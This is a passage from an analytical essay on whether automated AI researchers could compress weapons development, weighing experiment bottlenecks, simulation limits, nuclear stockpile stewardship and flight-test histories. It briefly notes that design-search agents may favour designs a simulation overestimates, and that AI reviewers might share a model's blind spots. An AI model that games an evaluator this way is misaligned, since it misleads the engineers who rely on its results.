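Suppose thinking (T) and experiments (E) both start at 1, so output is also 1, and then only thinking grows. If σ is 0.5, the exponents inside the brackets are −1 and the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ (1/T + 1/E). As T grows without limit, 1/T approaches 0 and output approaches 2 ÷ 1 = 2. If σ is 0.8, the inner exponents are −¼ and the outer one is −4. The thinking term again approaches 0, so output approaches (½)^−4 = 16.

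| Thinking, with experiments fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and other research inputs is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits the pace of research. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of almost anything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a formula with an elasticity of exactly 1, the lowest value at which more thinking alone can speed up research without limit.

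The dispute therefore depends on one number, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. Whether it is 0.8 or 1 matters more than whether there are a million automated researchers or a billion. At an elasticity of 1, a shortage of experiments increases the thinking needed to fit a century of research into a decade, but a ten-million-fold increase is easily enough. At 0.8, with equal weights, research effort can never rise more than 16-fold, so even infinitely many researchers couldn't produce the 620-fold increase. That would take an elasticity slightly above 0.9. If thinking gets a weight of 0.7, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, the ceilings are higher, at about 3-fold for an elasticity of 0.5 and 123-fold for 0.8, but a 620-fold increase still requires an elasticity of about 0.84.

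Running ten times as many experiments would raise the ceiling tenfold, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to run many more of them. They also think AI would reuse old data and spend the equivalent of millions of years of work designing the most useful experiments. But at an elasticity of 0.5, with equal weights, a 620-fold rise in research effort would take more than 300 times as many experiments, even with unlimited thinking.

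### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure the elasticity for AI research, where experiments consist of running programs on expensive chips. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power and researchers are substitutes.

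When Whitfill and Wu measure experiments by raw computing power, they get an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for thinking to replace experiments almost freely. But AI models became much larger, so an experiment close to the size of the newest model needed more and more computing power and became more expensive relative to wages. When they count experiments of that size instead, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

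Data from the same companies support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu also have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it practically fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

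For weapons, the estimate near zero is probably the better analogy, because engineers have to test a full-size weapon before they can rely on it, and those tests become more expensive as weapons become more complicated. But neither estimate applies directly to weapons. An AI company can rent more chips within days, while a military that wants more flight tests needs aircraft, ranges and crews. The data also describe companies that had somewhat more people or somewhat more chips than before, so they provide little evidence about what happens when thinking becomes a million times more plentiful.

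There is some evidence from other fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones reports his earlier estimates of how strongly research inputs depend on one another in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The inputs were complements in every field, and the median result corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5. That study compared teams with different people, so it measured how well one researcher can make up for another. It did not measure how well a researcher can make up for missing equipment, such as a wind tunnel, though it would be surprising if that were easier.

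Two newer models of AI research also allow for complements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution between research tasks of between 0 and 1, but by design leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes those shortages and treats human labour and training as further possible bottlenecks. These are assumptions about how research works, so they don't establish what the elasticity is.

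Jones suggests testing any field by asking whether an important part of its research has ever become vastly more productive and, if so, whether progress exploded. He notes that his computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Aircraft designers can also calculate vastly faster than the engineers who designed the U-2, but the F-35 took far longer to develop than the U-2 did.

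### A twelve-year programme

The same problem looks simpler in a single project. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a share *f* of the work becomes *k* times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/k)

In an invented example, a weapon takes 12 years to develop, with three years of design, two of decisions, three of building and four of testing, and no overlap between phases. Automated researchers speed up design and decisions, which take five of the 12 years.

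| | Design and decisions | Building | Testing | Total | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 5 years | 3 years | 4 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Thinking ten times faster | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Thinking takes no time | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Building and testing twice as fast as well | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Building and testing almost six times as fast as well | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 10 |

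Making thinking ten times faster gives almost all the benefit of making it instant. Any further speedup, even from superintelligence, saves at most another six months. To make the whole program ten times faster, building and testing would also have to shrink from seven years to 1.2.

The table slightly understates how much AI could speed up the programme, because engineers also think while they build and test. If they spent two of the four testing years working out why things failed, automated researchers could remove those two years too. The programme would then take five years, a speedup factor of 2.4.

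Amdahl's law is a special case of the two-input formula. Jones notes that the law combines the speeds of the parts as a harmonic mean, and the formula does the same when the elasticity is 0.5. With weights of five-twelfths for thinking and seven-twelfths for physical work, an elasticity of 0.5 limits the speed-up to 12/7, or about 1.7, as in the table. An elasticity of 0.8 would raise the limit to 8.6. The higher limit would be possible only if extra thinking let the programme do less building and testing, and Amdahl's law assumes it can't.

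### Choosing better experiments

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers could speed up AI research tenfold. He accepts that computing power for experiments would be the most important bottleneck, and that a million times more research effort wouldn't make progress a million times faster. But for a tenfold speedup, automated researchers would have to get ten times as much out of each experiment, and he finds it hard to believe that they couldn't.

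In the formula with equal weights, a million times more thinking yields a tenfold gain at an elasticity of about 0.77. Aschenbrenner's claim can therefore hold even if thinking and experiments are complements, as long as they aren't strong ones. At an elasticity of 0.5 it would be wrong, since even unlimited thinking would only double the output.

Many experiments fail because of avoidable mistakes, and Aschenbrenner imagines a thousand automated researchers spending the equivalent of a month checking the code before anyone runs it. Colleagues at AI companies told him that getting things right the first time, and running only the most informative experiments, could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. An intern at one company also told him that a senior researcher often turned down proposed experiments because he could already predict the results.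 An AI that had studied every experiment the company ever ran might develop much better judgement than that researcher.

AI researchers also test ideas on small models and extrapolate the results to large ones. When they find a more efficient way to train models, later experiments need less compute. Aschenbrenner therefore expects the bottleneck to ease as the research goes on.

Some of this would clearly help with weapons. A more careful check of the early design might have caught the F-35's weight problem, for example. Better judgement could also let engineers skip tests whose outcome they can predict. But progress on weapons doesn't automatically make experiments cheaper. A more efficient AI model frees up chips for the next experiment, whereas a better missile doesn't make the test range cheaper to use or available for more hours.

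If automated researchers cut the testing in the invented programme by the same factor of three to ten, and thinking took no time, testing would take between five and 16 months. Building prototypes would still take three years, so the overall compression factor would be between 2.8 and 3.5. To reach a factor of ten, the researchers would have to save as much on building too.

Aschenbrenner also records an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asks why the tens of thousands of academics working on machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading companies if extra effort is so valuable. An obvious answer is that academics have much less computing power. If that is the reason, then clever people don't easily find a way around a shortage of experiments, and whether they can is the point in dispute. This evidence is only suggestive, because academics also choose different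 problems and can't see what the companies are doing.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In a 2024 essay quoted by Jones, Amodei proposed a more useful way to ask the question, which is to think about intelligence the way economists think about labour or land. Economists speak of marginal returns, meaning the extra output from adding a little more of one input while everything else stays the same. For intelligence, the question becomes "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" If the answer is "not much", something else has become the limiting factor.

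Jones turns this idea into a model of a laboratory with a fixed budget. He divides research into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. If the elasticity is 0.5 and a third of the budget goes to machines, infinitely productive machines would make progress 2.25 times as fast, as long as people kept their present tasks. If AI did only half of the machines' tasks, and equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators did the rest as before, infinitely productive AI would speed up progress by only 44%.

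Research speeds up far more when AI takes over more of people's work than when machines get better at tasks they already do. In the same model, AI has to take over about half of researchers' tasks before a tenfold speedup becomes possible. To reach that speedup, the machines have to be about 100 times more productive than now if AI takes over 60% of the tasks, and about ten times more productive if it takes over 80%. If it takes over 90%, research could run at up to 225 times its present rate. Jones concludes that superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, but perhaps only modestly where experiments make up much of the work.

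These ceilings are high partly because, when thinking becomes almost free, the laboratory can spend the savings on whatever is still scarce. If it had been spending half its budget on thinking and half on experiments, it can now run twice as many experiments, so the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 doubles from two to four. A weapons programme could do the same only if more money bought more tests. The larger figures also assume that laboratory equipment improves as much as AI does.

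### Why AI research may be a misleading guide

Chan and colleagues ask whether AI research could overcome diminishing returns. They use almost the same formula as MacAskill and Moorhouse, but divide λ by β to get *r*, the returns to research effort. If AI did all AI research, progress would accelerate as long as *r* was above 1, because each improvement would add enough research effort to more than offset the growing difficulty. If *r* was below 1, progress would gradually slow.

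Chan and colleagues cite estimates that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. The estimates are very uncertain, and in two of the three branches the plausible range extends well below 1. Part of the measured progress may also have come from growing computing power rather than better ideas, in which case the true value of *r* is lower.

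The values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the economy as a whole give an *r* of only about 0.3 (¾ ÷ 2.4). New ideas apparently get harder to find much faster in ordinary technology than in AI. Weapons research could still speed up, because its automated workforce would come from outside the field and would keep growing for as long as AI kept improving. But better missiles don't speed up missile research the way better AI speeds up AI research. Even if AI research did speed up tenfold, that wouldn't show that the same researchers could speed up missile development tenfold. The 0.3 figure also may not be right for weapons, since it describes productivity across the economy.

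In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues convincingly that automated researchers would do more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. He points out that automation could increase research effort a millionfold, far more than the past growth in effort that was needed to sustain progress. It would be a strange coincidence if that increase were only just enough to keep progress at its current pace. The size of the speedup still depends on experiments, though.

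Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that AI progress could accelerate explosively even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow progress. Aschenbrenner concedes that if AI automates 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck, but he expects the last tasks in AI research to delay progress by only a couple of years. Weapons development has more of these remaining tasks, because it also requires machining parts and running test stands.

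A weapons programme could badly need its engineers and still gain little from a million more. To show that a larger workforce could matter a lot, Chan and colleagues also suggest imagining that AI companies had ten times fewer researchers, or slower ones, which would probably slow progress dramatically. That's plausible, but it doesn't mean that ten times more researchers would speed progress up as much. At an elasticity of 0.5, with equal weights and fixed experiments, cutting thinking to a tenth makes research 5.5 times slower, while multiplying it by ten makes research only 1.8 times faster.

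In their supplementary material, Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked these growth formulas only against growth of a few per cent a year. Taken literally, the formulas imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in finite time. This is impossible because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware has a limited speed.

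## How far can simulation replace physical tests?

A shortage of physical experiments would matter much less if simulations could replace most of them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say they think good simulations could often do this in biochemistry, materials science, robotics and even the social sciences. They don't list weapons, but engineers have simulated weapons for about as long as electronic computers have existed, so there is a long record to judge by.

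### Between the measurements and beyond them

An engineering simulation of an aircraft divides the aircraft and the air around it into millions of small cells. The program starts with the pressure, temperature and speed of the air in each cell, and uses the laws of physics to calculate what those values will be an instant later. It then repeats the calculation for each following instant. Smaller cells make the result more accurate, but halving their width gives eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the simulation takes about 16 times as much computing.

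Some things are smaller than any practical cell, such as the tiniest swirls in turbulent air or the start of a crack in metal. Engineers represent them with simplified formulas and adjust the constants until the results agree with experiments. They validate the simulation by comparing it with measurements they didn't use for the adjustment. A faster computer allows smaller cells, but it doesn't correct a wrong constant or supply a physical effect that the programmers left out.

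Suppose an engineer measures the drag on an artillery shell at 100, 150, 200 and 250 metres per second (the numbers are invented) and finds that in these tests it rises with the square of speed. She can fit a curve to the four points and predict the drag at 175 almost exactly. At 400 metres per second, the same curve gives 16 times the drag at 100, but the true figure might be twice that, because shock waves form around the shell near the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second. She could not have predicted this extra drag from her four measurements.

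A simulation of moving air would do better than her curve, because its equations produce shock waves whether or not anyone has measured them. This is the best reason to expect simulation to work in unfamiliar conditions. But at much higher speeds the air gets so hot that its molecules break apart, which the ordinary equations leave out. Modelers have to add the chemistry, using constants measured in experiments on hot air. Simulations are more reliable between measured conditions than beyond them, because an unknown effect in the middle would probably have affected the measurements on either side, while one that starts beyond the last measurement would not show up in the data.

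### Fast copies of slow programs

Detailed simulations can take hours or days, so engineers increasingly train AI models, called surrogate models, to imitate them. Engineers run the simulation thousands of times with different inputs, such as wing shapes and speeds, and record the results. They then train the surrogate until it gives nearly the same results for the same inputs. The surrogate can produce an answer for a new wing in a single quick calculation, without working through every cell and every instant.

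According to GovExec's *The right roadmap to defense innovation in space*, an opinion piece by a researcher in the field, computing that took six to eight hours can be done in about a second, more than 20,000 times faster. The piece also claims that accuracy hardly suffers, but gives no data. Producing the training examples still takes time. Ten thousand simulations of seven hours each would occupy one computer for eight years, or a thousand computers for about three days.

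A surrogate inherits the errors of the simulation it imitates, so if the simulation leaves out the chemistry of hot air, the surrogate will too. It also adds its own errors, especially for designs unlike its training examples, because it has learned patterns in the simulation's results, not the physics behind them. Some developers try to reduce this problem by building physical laws into the surrogate, an approach the GovExec piece recommends because real-world data will never cover every situation.

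Engineers can also correct a surrogate by retraining it on results from real tests. *Decomposition-Guided Diffusion Language Models for Inertial Confinement Fusion Prediction* (2026) cites work in which this narrowed the gap between simulated and real fusion experiments. But it notes that most fusion surrogates predict a single value, while real results vary a lot because tiny imperfections change the energy released. That would be a serious weakness in a weapons programme, because qualification depends on how badly a weapon could perform, and a surrogate that predicts only the typical result gives no information about that.

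### Wrong in both directions

Fusion research has one of the best public records of how large simulations compare with experiments. The National Ignition Facility fires a laser at a capsule of fuel. It was meant to reach ignition, the point at which the fuel releases more energy than the laser delivers. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) recounts that scientists predicted ignition with about one megajoule of laser energy. The facility delivers about two, yet for years it didn't reach ignition. Estimates of the energy required rose repeatedly, reaching about five to ten megajoules by 2022. Then, in December 2022, the facility achieved ignition with about two megajoules.

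The scientists had therefore been too optimistic at first and then too pessimistic, each time by a factor of two or more. But shortly before the successful experiment, a Livermore team combined simulations, a surrogate and data from earlier shots, and put the chance of ignition at about 74%. The prediction was impressive, but it came after more than a decade of experiments at the same facility and concerned a capsule similar to ones the team had already tried.

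AI agents can now do much of the routine work in this kind of research. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the US weapons laboratories that takes a goal in ordinary language. Its agents ran a fusion simulation, built a surrogate model, analysed the results and changed the shape of the capsule until it ignited in the simulation.

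In *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems*, Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) divided simulation work among several agents. One prepared the simulation's cells, another ran the jobs on a supercomputer, and another studied the results and proposed what to try next. In the largest trial, the agents steered 1,800 simulations of an instability that can spoil a fusion capsule. Human experts set the goals and could review the designs along the way. Menon and colleagues say scientists now spend much of their effort setting up and coordinating such runs by hand, so agents could save them a lot of time.

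These studies, though, used the simulation to judge whether the agents had improved a design. An agent that searches thousands of designs for the best result may even favor those whose performance the simulation overestimates. The only way to find out whether the designs perform as predicted is to build some of them and fire the laser at them.

### Thirty-four years without a nuclear explosion

The United States conducted its last nuclear explosive test in September 1992. Since then it has relied on stockpile stewardship, a programme that uses simulations, laboratory experiments and inspections of ageing warheads to judge whether the weapons still work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs the programme. This is the strongest case for simulation in weapons work, because the United States has gone more than three decades without the most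 important physical test, a nuclear explosion.

Officials and independent reviewers mostly agree that it has succeeded. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concluded that the country could keep its stockpile safe and reliable without nuclear explosions, provided it kept paying for the people and facilities. President Trump ordered new nuclear testing in October 2025, without making clear whether he meant explosions. But Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports that the admiral nominated to command US nuclear forces said existing methods are sufficient. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate in May 2026 that there was still no technical need for explosive tests, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* from TASS, the Russian state news agency.

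Stewardship still includes physical tests, however. At the same hearing, NNSA head Brandon Williams said that the agency conducts more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year. GAO's *Additional Actions Needed to Plan for Science, Technology, and Engineering Facilities* (2026) explains that experiments supply new data about the physics and validate the computer programs that the laboratories use to certify weapons. The NNSA's plan for the next 20 years includes 46 investments in scientific facilities. Some tests also reveal effects that separate experiments would miss. A member of the annual assessment team explains in Sandia National Laboratories' newspaper, Sandia Lab News (2025), that hardware reacts differently when engineers apply several stresses at once.

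The simulations also rely on data from more than a thousand past explosions. In its 2002 review, a National Academies committee assumed that the stockpile wouldn't depend on new nuclear designs that needed explosive tests. It also noted that most of the roughly 6,000 components in a typical weapon aren't nuclear, so engineers can test them as often as they like. The programme has therefore succeeded mainly at maintaining old designs.

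Some experts doubt that simulation can keep providing reliable assessments of even existing weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* argues that ageing, refurbishment and deliberate changes are making today's weapons different from the ones that exploded in tests. Without another explosion, nobody can settle whether the differences matter. According to The Cipher Brief's *What's Impacting Assurance in the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile?*, Los Alamos and Livermore in 2014 reported a gap in their ability to evaluate plutonium. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, identified the same gap two years later.

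### How close is close enough?

In the 2000s the US government considered a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which it hoped to certify without a test explosion. Thomas D'Agostino, then a senior NNSA official, was fully confident that it would work. He explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How to Test a (New) Nuclear Bomb* that the country had already tested designs from the same family. The JASON advisory group was more cautious. The Federation of American Scientists commentary *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution* reports that the group thought certification without a test was possible in principle but that the design wasn't ready for it. Congress later stopped funding the warhead, so the question remained open.

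The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* examined what certification would take. QMU stands for quantification of margins and uncertainties. The margin is how far a weapon's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs, and the uncertainty is how wrong the estimate could be. A large margin makes an imperfect simulation good enough. Better simulations and experiments reduce the uncertainty, and designers can increase the margin by accepting a less ambitious weapon.

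The committee thought that the laboratories could certify a design nearly identical to a tested one. It concluded that any certifiable design would have to be "close" to the archive of past tests, and that a design between two tested ones would deserve more confidence than one outside their range. But the laboratories had no agreed way to measure closeness, so experienced designers would have to make much of the judgement. The committee also criticised the experimental plan for allowing too little time for surprises, since one unexpected result in a major non-nuclear experiment could have delayed the whole project.

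This is a problem for anyone who expects simulation to deliver a century of new weapons, because the archive helps less the further a design departs from existing ones, and more valuable designs presumably depart further. The specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warn that if America resumed full tests, other countries would follow and catch up on nuclear knowledge. That warning makes sense only if explosions still provide knowledge that those countries can't get from computers.

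Stockpile stewardship doesn't prove that simulation could never support a radically new warhead. The United States produced no such warhead in the two decades after 1992, even though American computers became at least a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the government wasn't trying to build one. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* explains that Congress and successive administrations chose to refurbish existing warheads.

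In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) wants to develop weapons beyond those already planned, and to use AI to improve designs and speed up production. But he doesn't expect any single technology to make development fast while still meeting a warhead's engineering demands, and he insists that humans must stay accountable. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, reports that Los Alamos and Livermore say they have made warhead design calculations 20 times faster.

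### What the air does at high speed

High-speed flight has a more open record, because engineers can fly a new design and compare it with their predictions. The hardest problems come at hypersonic speeds, above about five times the speed of sound. One is predicting where the thin layer of air next to the vehicle's skin will change from smooth to turbulent flow, which can raise the heating several times over. This depends on slight roughness in the skin and faint disturbances in the air, which are hard to measure and therefore to simulate.

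Heat, chemistry and shape also affect one another. Hot air reacts with the vehicle's skin and wears it away, and the new shape changes the airflow and the heating. An accurate simulation of the air alone can therefore still mispredict how the vehicle will behave.

Ground tests have similar gaps. No wind tunnel reproduces the speed, temperature and density of hypersonic flight together for a full-size vehicle. Tunnels that come close to the temperatures of the fastest flights typically run for thousandths of a second, too short to heat a structure through. Some longer-running tunnels heat the air by burning fuel in it, which changes the air's chemistry. Noise from a tunnel's walls can also make the airflow turn turbulent earlier than it would in flight.

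The Space Shuttle's first return from orbit, in April 1981, shows how these gaps can affect a real flight. Engineers had spent tens of thousands of hours testing models of it in wind tunnels. At high speed, the nose pitched up more than they had predicted, and a flap at the back had to move about twice as far as planned to hold the vehicle steady. The astronauts landed safely because the flap could move that far. Engineers later traced most of the error to the chemistry of very hot air, which their tunnels hadn't reproduced. Later simulations that included this chemistry could explain what had happened, but the engineers already knew what to look for.

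A weapon called HTV-2 had less margin. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built it as an experimental glider that would travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. DARPA lost contact with it on both flights, in April 2010 and August 2011. On the first flight, it swung sideways more than predicted, which made it roll faster than its controls could correct. Engineers adjusted the design and the flight plan, and on the second flight it glided steadily for about three minutes. Models and ground tests had led them to expect its skin to wear gradually, but then larger pieces peeled off than anyone had predicted, and the resulting shock waves threw it into a roll.

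Some surprises came from ordinary hardware faults. The X-51, an American test vehicle with an air-breathing hypersonic engine, flew four times between 2010 and 2013, and only the last flight was a full success. The third failed because of a faulty control fin. Better airflow simulation wouldn't have helped much, but an automated researcher might have spotted the weakness while checking the design.

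Flight tests still supply data that models lack. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes a flight that measured the vibration and air loads on a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere. Engineers wanted the data to better predict those conditions for new vehicles.

The laboratories' best-known AI design of 2026 has the same purpose. Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026) describes a 3D-printed vehicle built to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would meet on its way to a target. Scientists used AI to develop it in five months instead of about two years, but they still needed to fly it to get the data. The first flights also covered only a small part of the intended conditions. NNSA (2026) says that the vehicle was dropped from 32,000 feet, and Sandia's article says it was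 half scale. Even without air resistance, a fall from that height would reach at most about 440 metres per second, while a warhead from a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at several kilometres per second.

### A trainer that looked finished

The T-7A, a training jet that Boeing developed with the Swedish company Saab, should have been an easier case because it flies at ordinary jet speeds and uses an engine that was already in service. Boeing designed it with detailed digital models that engineers and factory planners could share. The prototype first flew in December 2016, three years after Boeing had a firm concept. Boeing later said its methods had cut assembly hours by 80% and halved the time needed for software. The Air Force chose the aircraft in 2018, and many people in the Pentagon saw it as a model for future programmes.

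Problems appeared as the work moved from the prototypes to an aircraft the Air Force could use. The jet tended to rock from side to side at steep angles, and Boeing had to change the flight control software. Rocket sled tests of the ejection seats raised concerns about injuries. By May 2023, GAO had found unresolved problems with the escape system, the flight software, the training simulator and plans for maintenance. Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* (2023) reports that GAO also considered the latest schedule too optimistic. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that month that people had overhyped digital engineering. He thought it might save about 20% of time and cost, which would compress development time by a factor of 1.25.

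The faults took a long time to fix. DOT&E's *T-7A*, a report from the Pentagon's independent testing office, records a final exploratory sled test of the escape system in October 2024 and the first formal qualification tests in April and August 2025. The office also wouldn't accept the company prototypes' flights as formal test data because, according to Aviation Week's *T-7A Test Delays Continue, Production Decision Imminent*, those aircraft were too different from the later ones built for the Air Force. Boeing's fast start therefore produced useful experience but little of the evidence needed for qualification.

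In its 2026 assessment, GAO reported another T-7A delay, which moved the decision on full-rate production from January 2027 to January 2029. According to GAO, as quoted in MiGFlug's *T-7A Full-Rate Production Slips to 2029*, the programme needed extra engineering analysis, the software was taking longer than planned, and a shortage of mechanics and spare parts left too few test aircraft fit to fly. Most development testing should now end in April 2028, 11 years and four months after the prototype's first flight. The F-35 took the same time from its first flight to the end of development testing.

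The comparison is a little unfair to the T-7A, because the prototypes flew almost two years before the Air Force awarded a contract. The delay also doesn't show that digital design failed. A shortage of mechanics has nothing to do with simulation, and automated researchers could probably have helped with the analysis and the software. But the escape system had to protect people of different sizes in a violent ejection, and the flight controls had to cope with unsteady air at steep angles. Engineers needed physical tests to find out that neither design was good enough, even for a trainer that flies in a familiar range of speeds.

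### Could superintelligence get more from the same data?

All these predictions came from human engineers with limited time. Superintelligent researchers might do much better. They could reread every old test report, compare records that nobody has compared before, and find simulation errors that human specialists have missed. They could build thousands of alternative models and keep the ones that explain all the data. They could also devote the millions of years of work that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine to choosing the few physical tests still needed.

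MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. They say it achieved, in some ways, what would have taken experimenters millions of researcher-years. It's a good example of how much AI can usefully predict from existing data.

AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. Those proteins obey the same physics as the ones it predicts, and many have similar parts. Nobody has comparable data on hypersonic gliders that lost their skin in flight. For a really new weapon, engineers usually have an amount of test data closer to that from the two HTV-2 flights, and they have to get the rest from related vehicles, laboratory measurements and theory.

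Researchers can predict a lot from theory, because the basic laws that govern air, metal and explosives are already known. A superintelligence with enormous computing power could calculate some material properties from those laws instead of measuring them, although real materials also contain manufacturing flaws. It might well have predicted the Shuttle's pitch error, because the chemistry of hot air was understood well enough by 1981. Predicting the failure of HTV-2's skin would have been harder, because it depended on how a particular manufactured material came apart under a combination of heat and stress that no laboratory could reproduce.

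For a new range of conditions, researchers therefore need data on how the actual materials behave at those temperatures and pressures, and on how much their properties vary between batches. They also need tests that combine stresses, because hardware can react differently to heat and vibration together than to either alone. At least some tests need to be close to full size, because turbulence and heating don't simply scale up from a small physical model. Better computer models reduce how much of this data is needed, but they can't guarantee that nothing is missing.

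### How many tests would a good model save?

Simulation can still replace a great many tests. Suppose engineers have no model they trust and judge a missile only by whether it works. If ten flights in a row succeed, they can say with 95% confidence only that the missile works at least 74% of the time, because a missile with a 74% success rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all ten. To show with the same confidence that it works at least 99% of the time, they would need 299 successes in a row. No programme flies a large missile that often before qualifying it, so engineers already rely heavily on models and on tests of separate parts.

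Now suppose that a simulation predicts a 99% success rate, but the engineers think there is a 30% chance that it leaves out something important, in which case the missile would work only half the time. (These numbers are invented too.) Before any flight, the overall chance of success is:

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 84%

Each successful flight makes it less likely that the simulation has left something out. After three in a row, the chance that the next flight will work rises to about 96%.

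| Successful flights so far | Chance that the simulation leaves out something important | Chance that the next flight works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 84% |
| 1 | 18% | 90% |
| 3 | 5% | 96% |

In this example, three flights raise the engineers' confidence more than ten would without a model. That is a strong argument for simulation, and superintelligent researchers could do better still by choosing flights that test the most doubtful parts of the model. But almost all the remaining doubt concerns effects that the simulation leaves out, so running it faster would not reduce that doubt. The result also depends heavily on the 30%, which might be only 2% for a small change to a proven missile, so that one flight could be enough, but might need to be higher for a new kind of weapon.

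### Who would trust it?

Governments have sometimes trusted weapons they had never fully tested, including the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The National Academies' committee notes that the designers of the first two atomic bombs predicted their explosive power to within a factor of two. That was good enough in 1945. No certification office would accept such an error today, but a frightened government might. It would then get weapons sooner partly by lowering its standards, as the Navy did with Polaris, whose warheads turned out to have a dangerous flaw.

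Superintelligent researchers could greatly strengthen the evidence for a simulation, but officials would still have to judge that evidence. The committee wanted the laboratories to document their reasoning so that outside experts could check it, and the annual stockpile assessment already uses three independent teams. Human reviewers might struggle to follow a model built by a superintelligence. Other AI systems could review it quickly, but they might miss the same errors if they had learned from the same data. A flight test is persuasive partly because it doesn't depend on anyone's understanding of the model.

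The weapon's purpose also matters. A cheap drone that fails one time in six may still be useful, and its makers can fix it after it enters service. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a missile defence meant to stop every nuclear warhead, and so would leaving faults to be fixed in service. Aschenbrenner's argument depends most on decisive weapons, and the more decisive a weapon is meant to be, the more its owner stands to lose by relying on an untested prediction.

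Simulation will therefore probably remove most tests of small changes to familiar weapons, but far fewer of the tests that a new kind of weapon needs. The time testing takes also depends on more than the number of tests, because some failures appear only after earlier problems are fixed. DARPA's engineers saw the skin fail only after they had corrected the first flight's problem and flown again, 16 months after that first flight.

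## Which steps must follow one another?

A missile or an aircraft reaches its final design through test cycles, most of which have to follow one another. In each cycle, people make the parts, assemble them, check the result on the ground, fly it, collect the data, work out what went wrong and change the design.

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, writes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that human-level AI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks. But he also expects laboratories, factories and test ranges to become the scarce inputs, because AI can't assemble parts or measure physical conditions by itself. Whether both expectations can come true depends on how much of each development cycle is spent thinking.

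### Inside one test cycle

Making the parts is often the slowest step. A machine shop can cut a metal bracket in hours, but an order for a large forging may wait months in a supplier's queue, and solid rocket propellant has to cure for days after workers pour it into its case. Automated researchers could choose parts that are quick to make and order them earlier. Money helps more, because it buys priority, spare machines and a stock of half-finished parts.

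Assembly also depends mainly on people and tools. The Navy's new hypersonic missile takes much more labour to produce than Lockheed Martin expected, according to GAO findings reported by DefenseScoop (2026). The second battery of the Army's version, Dark Eagle, will arrive at least six months late because of "missing, inconsistent, and unclear work standards for missile production", according to GAO, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026). Automated researchers could write clear work standards very quickly, so AI could speed up some of the thinking involved even in assembly.

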